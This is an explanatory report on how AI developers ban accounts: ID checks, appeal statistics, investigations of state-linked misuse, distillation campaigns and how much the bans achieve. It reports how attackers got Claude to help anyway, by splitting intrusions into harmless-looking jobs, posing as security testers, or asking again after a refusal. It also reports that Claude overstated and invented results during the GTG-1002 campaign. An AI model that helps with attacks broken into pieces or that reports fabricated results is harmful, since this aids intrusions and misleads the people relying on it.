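An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie so that Persona can compare the faces. Persona stores the images, but Anthropic decides for how long and can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train its models on this data. The check can fail if the photograph is blurred or the document has expired, and the user may try again several times before having to ask for help.

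A passport shows a person's name and nationality, but not where she lives now or who owns the company she works for. If the office manager of the Singapore firm is Singaporean, she can pass the check with a genuine passport even though her employer is ineligible. The passport of a Russian programmer at an independent company in Amsterdam may raise doubts even though she and her employer are both eligible. Identity checks are better suited to confirming that a real person is behind an account and to recognising someone whose account the developer has already closed.

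### Closures after Russian and Chinese passports

In October 2026, users with Russian passports began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts straight after this check. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for another month two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar closures. But UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reported that others with Russian documents passed.

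Results were equally mixed for users who submitted Chinese passports. One user said they were approved on 31 October and reviewed again on 12 November, and that their account was then closed, EconoTimes reports. The second review fell on the day the new regional policy took effect, which may be a coincidence. Another subscriber lost access some time after passing a review with a Chinese passport.

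Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality caused any of the closures, and no independent evidence showed that it did, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic's list of supported places contains no rule about citizenship, and a strict nationality rule would not explain why some Russian and Chinese users passed the checks.

Doubts about residence could explain more of the pattern. Meduza reports that closures affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country, and the man in New Zealand had only a temporary visa. If Anthropic assumed that people live in the country that issued their document unless it had evidence otherwise, it would wrongly close accounts like his while keeping other emigrants' accounts open. Nobody outside the company knows whether it makes that assumption.

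The cause might also be the account's history. In an undated version of its help page, Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after verification. Someone who opened an account in Moscow could be banned for this even after moving to a supported country. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team accused him of violating the usage policy, without explaining how, and attributed his ban to "a large number of signals" that automated systems had detected and staff had reviewed. Tech Times UK could not establish whether the letter is genuine. If it is, the passport may have been only one of several pieces of evidence.

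At least one complaint seems to be explained by location rather than nationality. Comments that The Insider read suggest that a man who could export his old chats but could not win his appeal was in Russia at the time, so the ordinary location rule would have excluded him. Social media posts are also a poor sample, because people who lose an account have more reason to write about it than people who keep theirs. Showing that nationality matters would require comparing closure rates for users with different passports but otherwise similar accounts, and only Anthropic has those records.

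### How an accurate check closes the wrong accounts

Even a careful developer can wrongly close accounts. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1 million accounts, 1% of which belong to customers it bars. Its check catches 90% of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. It would flag 9,000 barred accounts and 19,800 permitted ones.

The check flags 9,000 of the 10,000 barred accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Only 31% of the 28,800 flagged accounts therefore belong to barred customers. If the developer closed every flagged account, more than two-thirds of the closures would be mistakes, and 1,000 barred customers would still have access.

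In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are barred, *c* the share of these that the check catches and *w* the share of permitted accounts that it wrongly flags, the fraction of flagged accounts that are barred is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*). When *p* is small, this fraction depends heavily on *w*. In the example, the developer would have to cut *w* from 2% to about 0.9% for even half of its flags to be correct.

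A developer would do better to check fewer people. Suppose other evidence narrowed the search to 100,000 suspicious accounts that included all 10,000 barred ones. The same check would still catch 9,000 of the barred accounts but would flag only 1,800 permitted ones, so 83% of its flags would be right. This is a good reason to ask only selected users for identification, as Anthropic does.

A second check can also help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose staff review all 28,800 flagged accounts and are exactly as accurate as the automated check. They would confirm 8,100 barred accounts and only 396 permitted ones, although they would miss another 900 barred accounts. But the two checks often make mistakes for the same reason. For example, the automated check might flag Russian emigrants because they visit their families in Russia, and the reviewers might then treat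 a Russian passport as confirmation. If the reviewers confirmed half of the wrong flags for such reasons, the developer would close 9,900 permitted accounts, more than the 8,100 barred ones.

### Appeals

Before closing an account, Anthropic may warn the customer, limit the speed or volume of use, or suspend access. A banned user can fill in an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the decision. According to the undated version of Anthropic's help page, users must log in to the banned account to reach the form. A business can also take the dispute to arbitration, though few small customers are likely to think an account is worth it.

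OpenAI likewise offers an appeal to anyone who thinks it has made a mistake and promises to "work to make things right". It also reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people. Meduza reported on 29 October that Anthropic had not commented on the complaints about Russian passports. On its help page, Anthropic says in general terms that it may ban accounts for a variety of reasons and that users can appeal. This leaves an emigrant to guess what went wrong. He could send a lease if he knew that Anthropic doubted his residence, but that wouldn't help if the problem was where he had opened the account.

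Anthropic's own *Transparency Hub*, updated on 23 July, is the source of press reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares these totals with those in its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
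|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals cover violations of all Anthropic's policies, and the company does not publish how many concerned location or ownership. They also end before the closures of October and November. The older figures may not include regional bans, because the August 2025 edition mentioned only the usage policy as a ground for enforcement. The January 2026 edition added the Supported Regions Policy.

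Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This could reflect more users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement, but the totals do not separate these causes. Successful appeals rose even faster. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Its 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4% of the bans, but that is not its error rate, because most banned users never appealed. Some knew they had broken the rules, and others may have given up or moved to another model.

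In the first half of 2026 there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. At that rate, the illustrative developer that closed all 28,800 flagged accounts would receive about 1,000 appeals. Even if every appeal came from a permitted customer and succeeded, about 18,800 permitted customers would remain locked out. Paying customers probably appeal more often than people who register accounts in bulk, so the number who remain locked out could be lower.

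## How accounts tied to state operations are found and closed

A police analyst in China can get around a developer's location rule with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes his traffic appear to come from another country. His sign-up details may look ordinary, but what he asks the model to do can still reveal that he works for the state. OpenAI and Anthropic employ investigators who look for such requests, close the accounts behind them and publish some of what they find.

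Nearly everything the public knows about these closures comes from the companies' own reports, and the companies choose the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the company's most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The reports can therefore show how state operations use the models, but not how common such operations are.

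### From a lead to a closed account

An investigation begins with a lead, usually from the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations it described in September 2026 through its own detection and investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and one from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform. A lead from Meta also started one of the investigations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

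The investigators then look for other accounts that the same people run. In one of Anthropic's cases, about 70 news sites looked like independent local newsrooms but shared a single hosting set-up that led back to one customer. In another, an operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Some clues are weak by themselves, such as two groups of Chinese accounts using the same exit point of a commercial VPN, which many unrelated customers might also use.

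A single request rarely proves that an account is tied to a state. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister, and used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model.

The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts. A model developer has an advantage over a social media platform here because it may see the planning as well as the finished posts. Staff of Iranian propaganda offices used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide from Anthropic, but repeatedly named their employers and job titles in their conversations with Claude. Once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public research and other companies' data to find out what happened to it.

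The developer then closes the accounts, usually for misuse, though the customer's location can be a second reason. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian security units for breaking both its usage policy and its Supported Regions Policy. The 70 news sites belonged to an advertising agency in France, where Anthropic offers its services, so Anthropic could ban the agency only for misuse.

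Afterwards the developer may send other platforms the web domains and account names it has found, and may warn victims and governments. It may not announce the operation publicly until much later. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic detected an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 (for "Generative Threat Group") in mid-September 2025 and announced it in mid-November.

### What an attribution claims

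OpenAI said that a few accounts "likely originated in China", which is a claim about where the users were. The accounts drafted emails offering paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts. The senders claimed to work for a firm in Hong Kong, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters normally used on the mainland and were mostly active during mainland business hours. This is fair evidence of location, but a private fraudster in Shanghai would leave the same traces as an intelligence officer there. OpenAI noted that the emails resembled an intelligence service's recruitment approach but did not name a service.

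When a developer describes a user as "linked to" or "associated with" an organisation, it is claiming a connection, but not that the organisation ordered the work or knew about it. One user built software for choosing which air defences to attack first, and Anthropic linked that user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* noted that Anthropic did not outright claim that the army itself had used Claude.

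"State-sponsored" is a much stronger claim, because it means that a government directed, paid for or otherwise supported the operation. Evidence of location or employment can't establish that unless something also indicates who set the tasks or received the results. Anthropic was more cautious about a group in Changsha that spied on about 50 organisations, calling its activity espionage without naming a state sponsor. At least two members were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected material that matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities, but it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China.

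Anthropic sometimes adds a level of confidence to a judgement. In intelligence work, this describes how good the evidence is rather than how probable the judgement is, and it applies only to that judgement. In a case of surveillance and recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic had "low confidence" that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency. It described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without that qualification.

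A company may also word an attribution more or less firmly in a later report than in the original. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a person "likely connected to a government entity" who asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs' travel. Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributed what appears to be the same request to "Chinese government entities", without the "likely". Anthropic's wording on GTG-1002 became less firm. In November 2025 it called the group "state-sponsored", with "high confidence" according to Fortune, but in September 2026 it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

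### ChatGPT users tied to the Chinese government

In 2025, OpenAI closed accounts over several requests, including one for help writing a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related were travelling. Another user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. That user may have been connecting from China through a VPN and said the client was a government.

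Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government body had ever used either tool. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI concluded that it was seeing use by individuals rather than institutional adoption by a government. These uses therefore had almost no measured effect, although a well-written proposal may have helped someone win a contract.

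OpenAI's February 2026 case involved a much larger operation, though CyberScoop reported that only one ChatGPT account was involved. OpenAI linked the account's user to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", and the reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT.

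OpenAI estimated from the status reports that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used Chinese AI models running on local machines. The tactics included filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents and impersonating US officials to frighten critics. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters the case had "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

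An official who writes a status report has a reason to exaggerate, so the numbers need independent support. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics, which makes it more likely that the operation was real but does not confirm the size of the staff. The closure took away an editing tool from an operation that already had other models.

### Comments on data centres and tariffs

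In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China. Users in the first cluster, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips arguing that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted this material on X beside links to genuine news stories.

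OpenAI judged that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described how to build believable personas and keep backup accounts in case a platform closed the first ones. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but the model refused.

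The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They used the vocabulary of Chinese public security work in their requests, and one user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for.

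Neither campaign seems to have persuaded many people. Most of the "Tech and Tariffs" posts that OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre posts spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. Nimmo told reporters that the debate over data centres had existed before the operation tried to interfere in it. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

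OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in how Americans see them. A related group of fake accounts on X also targeted the company by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Neither fact makes OpenAI's findings wrong, and it published screenshots that others can compare with the posts. But readers could easily take the report as a reason to suspect opponents of data centres, and OpenAI's own measurements don't support that suspicion.

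### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the GTG-1002 campaign, attackers used Anthropic's model to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

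The attackers built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The program kept track of the whole attack and fed the results of one job into the next. Each job, such as scanning a server or testing a password, could look legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

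People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second.

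Such a pace is good evidence that a program was sending the requests, since nobody types that fast, but much weaker evidence about how well the attack worked. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its findings, and a count of requests includes wasted work along with useful work.

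Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations. It had some evidence that the attackers had already passed their access to the victims' systems to other teams. Closing Claude accounts could not undo that, so the victims' best protection was the warning, which let them look for the intruders and lock them out.

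### State media and propaganda offices

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers Russian and Iranian cases as well as Chinese ones. Anthropic closed four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of a Russian state news outlet. This user turned Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user wrote captions and voiceover scripts for a Russian state broadcaster.

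Anthropic matched some of Claude's text with published material, including a Telegram post that had about 2,000 views and a script that went on air. It was highly confident that Claude's text reached Russian state media but couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. The outlets had editors and audiences before they used Claude, and they kept both after the ban.

The Iranian accounts belonged to people working in or for three state propaganda institutions. They used Claude to write operating manuals, plan campaigns and disguise official messages as the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one of them attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic's evidence included the users' own statements about where they worked, documents with official branding, and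 public sources that confirmed some of their roles.

Anthropic also banned a Russian-speaking hacking group that attacked Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers and diplomats. It considered its evidence consistent with public reports tying the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for an espionage group. The US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). None of the influence, surveillance or weapons cases in the September report came from North Korea, although Anthropic had mentioned in August 2025 that it blocked North Korean attempts.

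#### Operations from other countries

Anthropic also closed accounts used on behalf of states that have better relations with the United States. It linked one user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US security partner. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the Emirates. Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards.

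OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for material confined to a single community on a single platform, to Six. The table gives their ratings for ten operations. OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" and the African articles, and Anthropic rated the others.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to the developer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" posts | Accounts likely in China | One |
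| Pro-government posts in Kenya | A local operator | One |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | A local operator | Three |
| Iranian propaganda campaigns | People tied to three state institutions | Three |
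| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A user linked to UAE officials | Three |
| Articles in African news outlets | An account likely in Russia | Four (low end) |
| Radio broadcasts in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator | Four |

The two operations in Category Four had access to established news outlets. The Russian-speaking coordinator worked through a radio station that the Wagner group had founded and funded, according to All Eyes on Wagner. Having an audience seems to have mattered more than having access to a model. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion when posts from the same AI-generated batch drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands.

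The scale measures how far material spreads, which is a poor guide to some kinds of harm. A forged official letter can frighten a dissident even if nobody else sees it. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that judging Chinese influence operations by likes and retweets misses the point, because these operations combine online manipulation with offline coercion. By that standard, a harassment campaign with a low rating can still harm its victims.

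### What a closure leaves in place

By the time a developer closes an account for misuse, the user has usually got something from it. The surveillance system in Mali runs on local computers with local models, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ban stopped further design work but did not affect the system itself. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Before Anthropic banned it, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

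A refusal can stop a harmful request earlier, but users often get around it. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests made by one Iranian user, who had more success after splitting the work into small web-development jobs. In a Chinese case, Claude declined to produce a report for suppressing unrest, but when the user asked again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

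Hacking can also move faster than an investigation. Anthropic's inquiry into GTG-1002 took ten days, whereas a criminal group described in Anthropic's 2026 report took about three hours to go from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems. Closing the first account at once may alert the operators before investigators find the rest, but waiting lets the attack continue. In GTG-1002, Anthropic closed accounts one by one while it was still mapping the operation.

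People whose accounts are closed may open new ones. Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to try, and has built tools to detect that operator's habits, such as the fixed format of the requests. Detecting habits may work better than blocking an email address, which is easy to replace, but it works less well against someone who uses another customer's access. A French-speaking activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

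Operators can switch models too, and some already use several. The person running the account behind the African articles also used Google's Gemini, and the Chinese air-defence researcher ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. How much a closure disrupts a user's work depends on how much worse the alternative is for that task. It may set back someone who needs complex software by weeks but hardly affect someone who needs 50 short comments, so the number of closed accounts doesn't measure the disruption.

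### What outsiders can check

Soon after Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, security researchers complained that it gave defenders almost no usable information. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and malicious files that the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none, and it did not publish the evidence that led it to attribute the attack to a Chinese state sponsor. Some researchers also doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic described.

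The doubts about autonomy are harder to settle. Anthropic reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, which already automate much of network scanning and password cracking. It argued that the new element was Claude's ability to coordinate these tools. Outside researchers could test this only with logs showing which decisions Claude made and which the attackers' own program made for it, and only Anthropic and the attackers have those logs. The 80–90% figure is best treated as the company's estimate.

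Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, since it ended the report by urging security teams to experiment with AI for defence, a service it sells. Beijing denied involvement, The Express Tribune reported. After the September 2026 report, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of it and opposed smears against the country, while the Russian embassy in Washington did not answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. Such denials are weak evidence, because a government would probably issue them whether or not the accusation was true.

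The developers reply that disclosure helps other people protect themselves. Anthropic hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI gives a similar reason. The Kenyan case supports this argument, because Anthropic found it through OpenAI's tip. Victims can also benefit from a private warning that contains details the public report leaves out.

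The risk of helping operators avoid detection is a better reason to withhold detection methods than to withhold every address and file name. Anthropic's September 2026 report was more useful because it listed domains, social media accounts and malware for many of its cases. Outside organisations had also investigated some of the same activity. All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of the people behind the Central African operation, and Microsoft had published a report in July on the Russian hacking group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

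Influence operations are the easiest to check because they have to publish something. A researcher can search X for a cartoon or compare an article with the text a developer publishes. The Chinese surveillance users mostly wrote briefings for officials, which leave no public copy, so outsiders have little evidence besides Anthropic's account.

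## How much access the bans actually stop

A ban can reduce the number of excluded companies that use a model, how much they use it, or what they can do with AI, and these effects can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 excluded companies together secretly send a model a million requests a day, and the 100 heaviest users send 600,000 of them. If the developer closes the accounts of the other 900, it removes 90% of its excluded customers but only 40% of their use. If those 900 companies switch to another model that does their work equally well, the ban hasn't reduced what any of them can do.

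Developers publish more about the accounts they close than about how the bans affect adversaries' use of AI or their capabilities. Yet most of their reasons for the bans, such as keeping AI out of an adversary's military, concern capabilities.

### Chinese companies that kept using Claude

In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant Financial, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to Free Press Journal's account of the investigation. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not violate US or Chinese law.

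Anthropic replied that it prohibits "accessing or facilitating access to Claude in unsupported regions" and works with partners to find and ban accounts that break this rule. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), which quotes the reply, adds that the company already blocked payments from Chinese banks. In the quoted passage, Anthropic does not dispute the findings or say how many accounts it has closed.

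Anthropic wrote the ownership rule to stop arrangements like Ant's, so the findings are good evidence that some people got around it. The amount of access they got is hard to estimate, because the press accounts don't report how many employees used Claude or how often. The ban may also have reduced use at companies that kept some access. A ByteDance engineer can write code with a personal subscription, but ByteDance would struggle to build a product for millions of people on its engineers' subscriptions.

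Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers the company later judged to be violators provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is one rough indication of scale. It covers violators worldwide and leaves out any that Anthropic failed to identify.

### Closures in Russia

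Anthropic did not serve Russia before November 2026 either, but many Russians used Claude anyway. After the new policy took effect, Anthropic restricted about nine in ten active accounts in Russia in some way, according to Ivan Kopylov, the technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI. The restrictions ranged from a request for identification to full closure. Kopylov told the state news agency TASS that fewer than 5% of the users Anthropic asked for identification had passed the check.

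CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reported Kopylov's statement under a headline saying that up to 90% of Russian accounts had lost access. The headline goes further than the statement, but it may be close to correct. If every restricted account was either closed or asked for identification, and at least 95% of the users who were asked failed, then between about 86% and 90% of accounts lost access. But Kopylov did not say how many accounts were in each group, and some may have faced only milder limits.

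The estimate has a weak basis. MWS AI drew on information from people in the industry, a survey of people who pay for AI services, and social media posts, which overrepresent users who have lost accounts. Only Anthropic knows how many active accounts it had in Russia. MWS AI also sells AI services to Russian businesses, so it benefits if they come to see Claude as unreliable.

Even an accurate count of closed accounts would not show how many users came back through a reseller. Vedomosti reports an estimate that the Russian grey market in foreign AI models reached through Chinese proxies is worth 100–150 million roubles a month, which would be 1.2–1.8 billion roubles a year. Vedomosti doesn't say whether the estimate dates from before or after the November closures, so the estimate can't show whether they shrank the trade or drove more customers to it.

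### Distillation by barred laboratories

An AI laboratory can gain more from forbidden access than an ordinary company can, because it can train its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, the best known of the three outside China.

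Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, the operators concentrated on software engineering and "agentic" reasoning, in which a model works through a task in many steps.

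On 30 September, OpenAI also disclosed a campaign to obtain ChatGPT's hidden reasoning, the working that the model does before it answers and that OpenAI does not show to users. The campaign began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, according to Infobae (2026). OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and said it had completely stopped the group's activity by 28 July. Infobae's report does not name a company or country behind the campaign.

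| Campaign | Accused | Accounts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | More than 16 million exchanges |
| Anthropic's letter, covering 22 April–5 June 2026 | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and Qwen | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million exchanges |
| OpenAI's disclosure, peak of 24–25 July 2026 | Nobody named | More than 4,000 | 16,000 requests |

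The volumes in the table are not directly comparable because OpenAI counted only requests that matched a particular pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a campaign. A request that exposes hidden reasoning may also be more useful to a laboratory than one that returns an ordinary answer.

The Alibaba figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. The 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for connections between accounts. Its response to the February campaigns, which included tighter checks on the types of account most often abused, does not seem to have stopped large-scale extraction. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but a campaign of this size still took place after the new checks.

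#### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic said it had attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

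The US government has since backed the accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this does not claim the government directed them. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), so the advisory is not fully independent of their claims.

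None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory from The Next Web or other reporters, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The companies may have had legal or political reasons to say nothing, so their silence is not an admission.

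A lawsuit would test the evidence better, because both sides could demand documents. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over civil suits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Anthropic could still sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to find a defendant that had accepted its terms, which would be hard because the accounts were fraudulent.

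Even if the accusations are accurate, it is unclear how much the laboratories gained. The agencies wrote of billions of extracted tokens, which would be a small part of the trillions that developers use to train their largest models. The extracted text could still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason or write software. Caixin reports that the agencies alleged Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 in this way for its Kimi K3 model.

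### Whether extraction has fallen

Closing accounts did little to stop the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. The company wrote that new accounts replaced banned ones, and Just Security reports that this happened within hours. A laboratory whose account is banned therefore loses the cost of a new account and perhaps a few hours' work.

Later measures seem to have been more effective. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their protections from September, and that Anthropic said in October that illicit extraction from Claude had fallen by about 90–99%. If extraction had until then continued at the rate in the Alibaba letter, about 640,000 exchanges a day, that would leave between 6,400 and 64,000 a day.

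However, Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. Suppose laboratories make 20 million exchanges a month and Anthropic detects 80% of them, or 16 million. The laboratories then halve their activity and hide it better, so Anthropic detects only 10% of the remaining 10 million. Anthropic would report a fall from 16 million to 1 million, or 94%, when the real fall was 50%.

Researchers in China give some support to Anthropic's claim. CafeF reports that several told the Chinese technology site 36Kr they now needed up to ten attempts to collect data they could once get in one, and still had to filter and clean the results. If laboratories kept making the same number of attempts, a tenfold drop in the success rate would mean 90% less usable data, which matches the low end of Anthropic's range. These researchers had no obvious reason to help Anthropic, although researchers at a laboratory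 that has fallen behind might welcome an outside explanation.

A developer can also reduce what a laboratory gains without closing any accounts. The three US agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would make the distillers' training data worse. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know. Unlike someone whose account had been closed, that customer could not appeal.

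### What an excluded customer loses

A company that loses access to Claude can still use other models, so it loses at most the difference between the best model denied to it and the best one it can still get. It may lose less if either model can do the work it needs, or if it can still use the denied one through a reseller.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

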